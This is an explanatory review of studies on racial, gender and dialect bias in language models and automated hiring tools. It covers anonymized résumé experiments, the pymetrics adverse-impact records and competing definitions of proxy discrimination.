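The most influential finding is that training on human preference ratings seemed to reduce overt prejudice but not covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without such feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, and scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the average for covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Larger models also showed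 less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but more covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers recognize open racism and train against it, but take no comparable steps against prejudice about dialect. However, the feedback result comes from only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from any other changes OpenAI made between them.

### Dialect prejudice in newer models

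Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both dialects, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

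| Question | Average change (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest gap, in ratings of professional tone, is the hardest to interpret because many people use "professional" to mean "in standard English". Törnberg argues that nothing in the dialect's grammar justifies the lower rating, but it could accurately reflect that usage. The gaps in ratings of intelligence and anger are better evidence of prejudice, because the two versions had the same content.

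In a separate experiment, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the form of discrimination that auditors check most often, but haven't corrected how models respond to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues described the same pattern in models several generations older.

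Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) ran one of two smaller replications, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*. They asked three models whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and for about half of the standard versions, but Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on this question. Some of the pairs also differed in more than dialect. For instance, "I am exhausted" was paired with "I be tired as hell", and a model might react to the swearing.

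In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when a model was shown both versions of a tweet at once, as it might be when ranking job applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects, which seems to contradict the finding that models give more favourable answers when a group is named. But Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a piece of text. Training a model to describe a group favourably may not improve how it rates text in that group's dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that using names, dialect or past conversations as the cue can lead to different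 conclusions about the same model.

### Factual questions after real conversations

Most chatbot users don't write in a strongly marked dialect, and they want answers rather than assessments of their character, so Kearney and colleagues tested whether a model's factual answers depend on who is asking. They took 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, a dataset that also records participants' age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They added each question in their set, one at a time, to the end of each conversation, as though the same user had asked it. They ran the test on Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

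The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts, and what starting salary to ask for. The correct answers did not depend on the user's identity. A doctor checked this for the medical questions, which asked whether to seek help for a symptom.

The researchers report two measures, sensitivity and direction. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers differed significantly between two groups. Direction is whether the differences favoured the same outcome across the whole set. A model could become more likely to recommend a doctor to one group on 25 questions out of 100 and less likely on another 25. Its sensitivity would be 50 per cent, but the group would get the same number of recommendations overall.

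Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to just under half of the medical questions, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. Overall, it was more likely to advise Black users than White users to seek medical attention. For some groups and subjects, answers differed significantly on more than half of the questions.

| Subject | Main consistent differences |
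|---|---|
| Medical advice | Both models tended to recommend care more often to non-White users than to White users, except those of mixed ethnicity, and less often to older users |
| Legal rights | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men; Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users |
| Government benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible |
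| Political facts | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary users and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users and older users |
| Salary | Both models suggested less to non-White users and older users; the largest average differences were just over $400 |

The two models' directions tended to agree across groups in medicine (a correlation of 0.68) and politics (0.81). In law they tended to be opposite (−0.52), so one model often favoured a group that the other disfavoured. A single stereotype shared by both models would not produce the result in law.

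The study's design makes its findings less general than they sound. The researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences have the most effect. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the comparison with White participants may partly reflect region. Kearney and colleagues also did not separate how people wrote from what they wrote about, so the changes their title attributes to "the way you talk" may be partly due to the subject of the conversation. They note that some users may also have stated their identity outright.

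### Topics as proxies

Neplenbroek and colleagues investigated this question in 2026, combining PRISM with a second set of 26,521 conversations from India and the US. They drew 50 questions from each of the five subjects and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They recorded the answer each model gave, whereas Kearney and colleagues had measured the probability of "yes". Their method would detect a move in that probability from 60 to 62 per cent, even though the user would see the same answer.

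Many differences between groups were again statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no subjects, those two groups got different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations had a far larger effect. Recommended salaries for the same jobs differed by as much as $20,000 depending on which conversation came first.

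The best predictor of these differences was the topic of the conversation. Models recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budgeting or looking for work. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, for no obvious reason. Topics also varied between groups of users. Younger users talked more about job searches, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and such conversations led to more liberal answers.

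Topic is therefore a proxy for users' characteristics, much like neighbourhood in a lending model, but it explains only part of their influence. Adding topic to the statistical models typically reduced that influence by about 14 per cent. Some of the remainder may be due to the topic labels for PRISM, which were coarse and did not cover 30 per cent of the conversations. For an individual user, the larger problem may be that an earlier chat about a holiday can change a salary recommendation at all.

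A chatbot with a memory can carry such effects into later conversations, so that a view expressed on one subject affects answers on others. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, created users with typical Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They gave these views to ChatGPT-4o either through its settings or through conversations that it saved to memory, without mentioning a party. In new sessions, they asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers for the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic user "democracy" and "global". The answers for a user with no stated views shared the most words with those for the Democratic user whose views were in the settings. The study is small, and opposition to legal abortion reveals someone's politics far more clearly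 than writing style reveals their age.

### Locating the effect inside a model

Implicit personalization means that a model adapts its answer to characteristics the user never stated. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for its source in the activations of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They generated matched five-turn dialogues that followed the same outline, with or without cues such as the African American holiday Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or playground games. Each dialogue ended with a request for five film recommendations.

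Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations. This may be because the models' default recommendations already resemble those they would give a White user, but the experiment did not test this.

To find where the change arises, the researchers used activation patching. They first ran the dialogue with cues and saved the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They then ran the neutral dialogue and, at a single layer, replaced its activations with the saved ones. If the probabilities for the next word now look like those of the dialogue with cues, that layer carries the effect. The score for a layer is approximately

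1 − *D*(patched, cued) / *D*(neutral, cued),

where *D* is a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. A score of 1 means that the swap reproduces the effect completely, and 0 means that it does nothing.

The highest-scoring layers varied with the model and the type of cue, so the researchers used the top ten for each combination. At these layers, the more the activations differed between the matched dialogues, the more the recommendations differed. The correlation reached 0.87 but was weak for the White cues. When a dialogue contained cues for two characteristics, such as race and gender, the recommendations changed by 28 to 38 per cent less than the sum of the separate effects.

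Yan and colleagues then tried to remove the effect in three of the models. They averaged the difference in activations for one characteristic to get a direction *v*, and while the model was answering they replaced its activations *h* with

*h* − *α*(*v* · *h*)*v*.

With *α* = 1, this removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*, and larger values reverse that part's direction. At *α* = 5, the share of films associated with a racial group fell by 12.8 percentage points in one test on Qwen3-8B, or about two-thirds of a film in a list of five. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. On Qwen3-8B, the intervention shifted the plots of the recommended films up to 9.2 times as far as an instruction to ignore demographics did. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

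The method was less effective at removing one characteristic while leaving another alone. It significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 attempts, and content linked to the other characteristic stayed the same in only three of those seven.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models inferred anyone's identity. A person who has been discussing Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model is continuing the subject, much as it would recommend films about sailing after a chat about boats. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this explanation from inference about the person's identity.

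### Hearing a voice without using it

Speech provides a clearer test, because a voice can reveal gender or age while the words stay the same. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, evaluated eight models that accept spoken input, using mostly synthetic voices. On average, the models correctly identified the speaker's gender for 95.2 per cent of female voices and 83.2 per cent of male voices.

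The models made little use of this ability. In one task, the researchers told them to personalize their answer to the speaker's voice and offered a choice between otherwise identical products, such as a men's razor and a women's razor. The models chose correctly for 66.4 per cent of female speakers and 51.1 per cent of male speakers. On health questions whose answers depend on sex, the figures were 82.6 and 31.9 per cent. The models also leaned towards the women's answers when they received only a transcript, so most of their apparent success with female speakers came from this default. Accuracy rose sharply for both groups when the prompt stated the speaker's gender.

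The same separation appeared in a test of stereotypes, in which models chose between a stereotyped continuation of what someone had said and one that went against the stereotype. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 88.1 per cent of elderly voices but chose the stereotyped continuation for them only 53.1 per cent of the time. When the prompt also stated that the speaker was elderly, that rate rose to 85.3 per cent. The choices of another model, Voxtral, looked just as balanced, but it recognized only 13.4 per cent of elderly voices, so it had little opportunity to stereotype them.

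These results are strong evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use everything it can detect. They also reverse the pattern in the dialect experiments, where the dialect itself brought out worse stereotypes than naming the group did. A likely reason is that dialect reaches a language model as text, which is what it learned its associations from, while a voice reaches it through a separate component. Ambilduke and colleagues found that most of the stereotyping came from the underlying text model, and a written label such as "elderly" goes directly to that model.

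### When is adaptation wanted?

A good assistant adapts to its users to some extent, but researchers disagree about which adaptations are appropriate. Ambilduke and colleagues accept personalization by age or gender only when the user asks for it. They point out that another test of speech models gives credit for tailoring an answer to the speaker's gender without a request, and a third gives credit for imitating the speaker's accent. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on one benchmark by teaching it behaviour that another counts as a fault.

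The rule leaves the decision to the user, but it is too strict in some cases. Yan and colleagues note that a child may benefit from age-appropriate film recommendations, and a child is unlikely to ask for them. Someone who writes in hesitant English may also welcome shorter sentences without asking for them.

An alternative test is whether the characteristic changes what a good answer would be. Kearney and colleagues built their questions on this principle, since a person's ethnicity has no bearing on whether a landlord may enter a flat. Under this principle, a model can change its manner but should keep the facts the same, which models do not reliably do. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which models gave less factual answers to users whose biographies suggested weaker English or less education. Dialect calls for the same distinction, because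 a model has to recognize African American English to understand a question written in it but does not need to judge the writer's intelligence.

The hardest cases are those in which a characteristic matters but the model can only guess at it. For example, the right answer to some health questions depends on biological sex, which a model can't reliably infer from a voice. Asking lets the user answer or decline, whereas the user may never learn about a guess that the model doesn't mention.

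## Does removing names from job applications make AI screening blind to race and gender?

Job applicants, unlike chatbot users, usually can't correct a model's wrong guess about who they are, so some employers delete names and contact details before a model reads the application. The Singapore experiment that included the Tamil résumé tested how much the remaining details reveal about the applicant.

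### One hundred résumés in 40 versions

Tan and colleagues collected 100 job descriptions, five for each of 20 occupations, and left out any that specified a language or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one neutral résumé for each job. It gave every candidate small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that extra details could raise a score as well as lower it.

The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of it for each combination of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders. One Chinese man's version lists Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics for neighbours and building computers. One Indian woman's version lists Tamil, classical Indian dance, teaching dance to girls and sewing traditional outfits. This produced 4,000 nameless résumés. The 40 versions for each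 job had identical qualifications and work history.

When the researchers asked models to guess each candidate's group, they measured success with the F1 score, which combines two rates. For the Malay group, precision is the share of résumés labelled Malay that really are Malay versions, and recall is the share of Malay versions that the model labels Malay. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

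A model with 90 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall has an F1 score of 0.72, and only a model that makes no mistakes scores 1. The average F1 across groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, depending on the model.

The languages listed on an application were enough to reveal ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with all four kinds of detail and about the same with languages alone, but only 0.130 with all four removed. That is below the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four groups, probably because the model could also answer "unsure". However, the researchers always removed languages last, so the drop doesn't show that removing only languages would hide ethnicity, because a model might still infer it from other details, such as volunteering at a mosque.

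Gender emerged more gradually. F1 was 0.474 with languages alone, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

### Who came out ahead

Tan and colleagues tested 18 models in two ways. In the first, a model chose between a résumé with the added section and the neutral résumé without it, and a tie counted as half a win. In the second, the model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group received the top score for a job.

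The gap between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the first test and 6.3 in the second. Chinese men usually ranked first. Indian candidates did worst in the direct choice and Malay women in the scoring. The order of the groups was moderately to strongly consistent across models, but the gap ranged from 3.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 12 for Gemma 3 12B across both tests. Men ranked above women within all four ethnic groups in the scoring, but only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates in the direct choice.

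Models chose the versions for all four ethnic groups over the neutral résumé more often than not. In gender-balanced occupations, for example, they chose the Chinese versions 64.8 per cent of the time and the Indian versions 58.0 per cent. Models seem to favour a résumé with an extra section, whatever the section contains, so the evidence about ethnicity is in the differences between groups.

Small differences in score can still decide who gets an interview. On average, a group reached the top score for only about 30 per cent of jobs, even though all the candidates for each job had the same qualifications. Telling four of the models to give identical candidates identical scores hardly changed the gap between groups.

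The researchers also asked the models to explain each decision in two or three sentences before giving it. The average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct choice and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. But in the direct choice, the gap grew for nine models and shrank for the other nine, and none of the tests for a consistent effect was significant. The data support only the weaker conclusion that asking for explanations does not reliably reduce bias, though Tan and colleagues write that it "may amplify bias".

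### Is a hobby irrelevant to the job?

These gaps count as errors only if the added details are irrelevant to the job. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) formalize this assumption in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. For any given job, they classify every attribute of a candidate as relevant or irrelevant. A valid screener treats two candidates as equal if they have the same relevant attributes, and prefers a candidate who has all of the other's relevant attributes and at least one more.

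Even with a clear definition, the attributes are difficult to sort. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club may be a sign of technical interest. But they reply that the ethnic groups ranked in much the same order in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations, which would be surprising if the details suited only certain jobs.

That reply doesn't cover qualities that help in any job. In the activity lists that Tan and colleagues published, seven of the ten Chinese versions name a position such as captain, president or sergeant, compared with one of the ten Indian versions and none of the ten Malay versions. A screener that ignores ethnicity could still prefer the Chinese candidates because they appear to have more leadership experience.

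A follow-up experiment avoided this problem by giving four models résumés that differed from the neutral version only in a line listing languages. The version with Mandarin had the highest win rate in all four models, and the gap between the best and worst language groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. This is the study's best evidence that models rely on a cue to ethnicity, although they may also favor Mandarin as a useful skill, since about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese.

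### What happens when the name stays

Removing names can only help if names were affecting decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created pairs of US candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and asked the models whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

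GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no gap.

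Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that it came from changes in how developers train models after the initial text-prediction stage. One model is weak evidence for a whole generation, and the experiment did not examine training. But the results for later models still complicate the case for anonymization, because with most of those models, deleting names would remove a small advantage for Black candidates and leave in place any disadvantage from other details.

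Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured the gender gap in AI salary estimates. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

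The researchers then used 300 of the résumés to separate the header (name, title and pronouns) from the gendered wording. They tested four models in both roles.

| Change | Role | Cases with a significantly higher salary | Size of the significant increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male header instead of female | Ordinary recruiter | 3 of 4 models | 1.19 to 1.47% |
| Male header instead of female | Senior expert | 1 of 4 models | 1.99% |
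| Male-coded wording instead of female-coded | Ordinary recruiter | 4 of 4 models | 1.03 to 2.48% |
| Male-coded wording instead of female-coded | Senior expert | 4 of 4 models | 1.49 to 2.85% |

When DeepSeek acted as an ordinary recruiter, the total gap was 2.50 per cent, with 1.47 per cent from the header and 1.03 per cent from the wording. Deleting the header would remove only the 1.47 per cent. But some of the wording could matter to an employer, since "technical lead" and "people manager" can describe different work. Keita and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped phrases and did not check them with human raters, so the size of the wording effect on ordinary résumés is unknown.

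Their results on race were less consistent. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Some cues were also weaker than others. When the researchers asked four models to identify each candidate's group, the models labelled the White versions as White only 8 per cent of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

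### A name that disappears too late

The stage at which an employer removes the name also matters. Some hiring systems use one model to summarize a résumé and pass the summary to a recruiter or a second model. In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote nearly a million such summaries of synthetic résumés. The researchers changed only the applicant's name, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The instructions required neutral pronouns, and 99.6 per cent of the summaries left out the applicant's first name, so they would have looked anonymous to a reader.

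Changing the name hardly affected the factual sentences, but it occasionally changed the assessment. For one chief executive job, Llama's summary under an Asian woman's name mentioned "the ability to direct staff", while its summary under a Black man's name listed "staff management" as though he had already done it.

Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate applicants from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the same résumé's ratings differed by at least two points across the eight names.

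| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the judges saw only the assessment sentence, no group gained a meaningful advantage on average, so an audit comparing group averages would find nothing wrong. But an individual applicant's rating could still depend on the name. Showing the judges the full summary removed most of the extra variation, presumably because the factual sentences gave them a steadier basis for their ratings.

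Much of this instability isn't specific to names. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where changing the name altered the assessment unusually strongly, rerunning the model with the same name and a different random seed also produced an unusually large change. Changing the name seems mostly to affect cases where almost any change would have altered the wording.

### Anonymous interviews

An interview contains far more of a person's own language than a résumé. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, compared transcripts of video interviews with 99 Indian and 95 UK job seekers. They replaced names, cities and organizations with placeholders and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to score each transcript from 1 to 5. Median scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. The UK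 group still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability after the researchers adjusted for vocabulary range, sentence length, readability, and hedging or assertive words.

In a second test, the researchers inserted names that signalled different genders, regions and castes into 50 of the Indian transcripts. GPT-4o's scores showed no robust differences, so something other than the speakers' names lowered the Indian group's scores in the first test.

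Culture may not explain the difference in scores either. The two groups gave different answers to the interview questions, so the transcripts are not matched pairs that differ only in culture. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The adjustment for vocabulary and sentence length does not correct for age or experience. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Without an independent judgement of how good the answers were, Rao and colleagues can't tell a biased score from an accurate one.

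### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | What differed | Output | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Choice or score | Chinese and Caucasian candidates; men in the scoring test |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Phone interview, yes or no | Black and female candidates in most models since 2024 |
| Keita and colleagues | Header, affiliations and gendered wording | Salary estimate | Men |
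| Nghiem and colleagues | Name seen by the summarizing model | Rating based on the assessment sentence | No group consistently |
| Rao and colleagues | The whole interview | Interview scores | UK speakers |

The type of cue probably explains much of the conflict. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter in the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male header lowered the estimated salary by 0.41 per cent, which could be due to chance, while male-coded wording raised it by 1.03 per cent. Törnberg's tests showed a similar contrast between names and dialect, so audits that change only names may find the least bias.

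The results also depend on what the model is asked. Women earn less than comparable men in many labour markets, so a model may give a woman a lower salary estimate because it is predicting what employers pay. Deciding whether to interview her doesn't require that prediction. The model's age also matters, since GPT-3.5 favoured men in both studies that included it. But age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, also gave men higher salaries when the header and wording changed together.

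The studies also differ in how they turn a model's preferences into results. In a yes-or-no test, a slight preference changes the result only if the candidate is close to the cutoff. In the top-score test used by Tan and colleagues, losing by one point counts the same as losing by 20. A forced choice between equally qualified candidates always produces a winner, and Castleman and colleagues found that models often picked one even when they could decline to choose. Some of the models favoured Black and female candidates for jobs such as software engineer. Karvonen and Marks found a preference in the same direction, of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, when they added realistic details to the hiring task.

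None of these experiments varied the cue, the question and the model generation together, so we don't yet know how much each contributes. An employer would learn more by testing its own model on the decision it has to make.

### Four million real applications

Most of these experiments used invented applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real ones from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

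The pymetrics models scored applicants using only features of their gameplay in 12 or 16 online games, which were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. They were not language models and did not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics collected the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role and trained a model to distinguish it from the gameplay of random people in its database. The model recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, about 58 per cent of applicants for an average position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without a person looking at them.

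This went further than deleting names, because the input did not describe the applicant's background at all. Pymetrics also aimed to remove bias from every model before use. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training procedure constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. The company's researchers later compared recommendation rates across all applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

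### The four-fifths rule

Adverse impact is a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for the most-selected group. US regulators usually judge it by the four-fifths rule, which compares the two rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant, so that a few chance rejections for a position with few applicants would not count as adverse impact.

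The result depends on which applications go into the calculation. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for a warehouse job and the same numbers for a finance job.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.83 |

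The finance model fails the test, but the vendor passes when an auditor pools the two positions. If the warehouse model had recommended 80 Black applicants instead of 60, the pooled rates would be equal and would not show the problem in finance.

The same thing happened with the real data. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and White rates, is 0.90, well above the limit. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, including a racial group only if at least 30 applicants for that position had reported belonging to it.

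| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Share of its applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.62% | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 5.32% | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 0.80% | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.09% |

These figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent. If the models behind the affected positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a news summary by the researchers, gives the 26 per cent as a share of Black applicants, but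 in the paper it is a share of applications from Black applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines already call for a separate analysis of each job, because the guidelines are meant to detect discrimination by a particular employer. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but lets vendors give auditors combined data from several employers. The city's worked example appears to merge all of this data, so a vendor could pass the audit the same way as the vendor in the table.

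The vendor screened applicants for many jobs and reused each person's gameplay for applications over the next 330 days, so someone rejected by one model was more likely to be rejected by the next. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. An applicant who does badly for reasons connected with group membership may therefore face the same obstacle at several employers.

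### What the records cannot show about cause

The pymetrics data show that recommendation rates differed by race, but not why. The models may have relied on habits of play that vary between groups and have nothing to do with the job. They may also have learned from an unrepresentative workforce, since a firm whose best-known employees were mostly White would have supplied mostly White examples of success. Or the applicants for some positions may have differed by race in traits that affect performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, so they can't choose between these explanations.

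Counterfactual pairs can't settle the question either, because the same person can't replay the games as a member of another race. Changing one feature of the gameplay at a time would show which features a model relies on, but not why they differ between groups.

About 60 per cent of the records also lack the applicant's race. Bommasani and colleagues think their count of affected applications is therefore too low, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to analyse. They are probably right about the totals, but the measured gaps could be too large or too small if applicants who reported their race played differently from those who did not.

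Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. A court may also consider whether a less discriminatory method would have met the same business need, and the researchers could not see what alternatives pymetrics had considered. The records also do not show whom the employers hired.

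## How much weight should a model give to a detail linked to group membership?

The pymetrics records show whom the models recommended, but not whether the distinctions they made between applicants were justified. The same doubt can arise over a single decision. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose which of two patients a doctor sees first. Their test results are almost identical, but one lives beside a quarry and works there, while the other lives across town and works in an office. Swapping only their postcodes and occupations changes which patient the model puts first.

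A model that ranks people from a quarry district differently may be responding properly to information, because quarry dust damages the lungs. But if most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority, the model may instead be ranking them differently for reasons unrelated to health. A counterfactual pair gives the same result in both cases. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, use a similar example to argue that auditors should compare a model's reliance on such details with what the details predict.

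### Definitions of proxy discrimination

Researchers often call the improper response proxy discrimination, but they disagree about what the term means. Tschantz compares their definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*. An auditor's verdict on the quarry worker depends on which definition the auditor picks.

Under the simplest definition, which is statistical, a proxy is any input that correlates with a protected attribute. Postcode and occupation both qualify if most people in the district and the quarry belong to the minority. Almost every other input qualifies too, since most correlate at least weakly with race. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to accuse a model of racial discrimination for using it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The quarry worker's occupation is a similar case, because dust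 harms lungs regardless of ethnicity.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) offers a stricter version for single decisions. An explanation such as "lives beside the quarry and works in it" is a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected attribute but everyone it applies to has the same value of that attribute. The explanation would not qualify if even one member of the majority group also lived beside the quarry and worked in it.

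Kilbertus and colleagues instead define a proxy as something downstream of the protected attribute in a causal diagram. Postcode qualifies if ethnicity affected where people could live, for example because landlords turned minority tenants away, and occupation qualifies if ethnicity affected who could get an office job. The hospital's records are unlikely to show whether either happened. Tschantz also points out that a useful proxy may not be caused by what it stands in for. An employer could avoid workers with high medical costs by hiring only people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both that willingness and low medical costs, but neither causes the other.

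Other definitions require the model to use the input. Datta and colleagues ask whether changing the input alone can change the output, which is what a counterfactual pair tests. Kilbertus and colleagues let everything that depends on the input change with it. Suppose quarry work directly raised a patient's priority but also led to company health checks that lowered it by the same amount. The model would then use occupation according to Datta and colleagues, but not according to Kilbertus and colleagues. Neither test shows why the model uses the input.

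Giving weight to a detail linked to group membership may be discriminatory because somebody intended it to disadvantage the group. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes an employer that rejects applicants by postcode to hide ethnic discrimination, a practice known as masking. A hospital administrator who added postcode to a model to push minority patients down the list would be doing the same, even if postcode also predicted illness. However, accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common. If discrimination required intent, two hospitals could run identical models and only one would be discriminating.

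Prince and Schwarcz instead define proxy discrimination as the use of an input that is useful because it tracks the protected attribute. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) imagines a bank that can predict loan defaults from two details, a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both details lose all their predictive power, which shows that they predicted default only because they tracked divorce. Adding ethnicity to the hospital's model should leave most of occupation's predictive power intact, but postcode might lose most of its power unless the dust also reaches the houses.

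This definition comes closest to separating information from a label. But the test needs data on ethnicity, and like other comparisons based on omitted-variable bias, its results can depend on how the statistician fits the model. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct. He treats proxy discrimination as a cluster of concerns and warns that banning every proxy would rule out almost all classification.

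### Should a model use a proxy that predicts the outcome?

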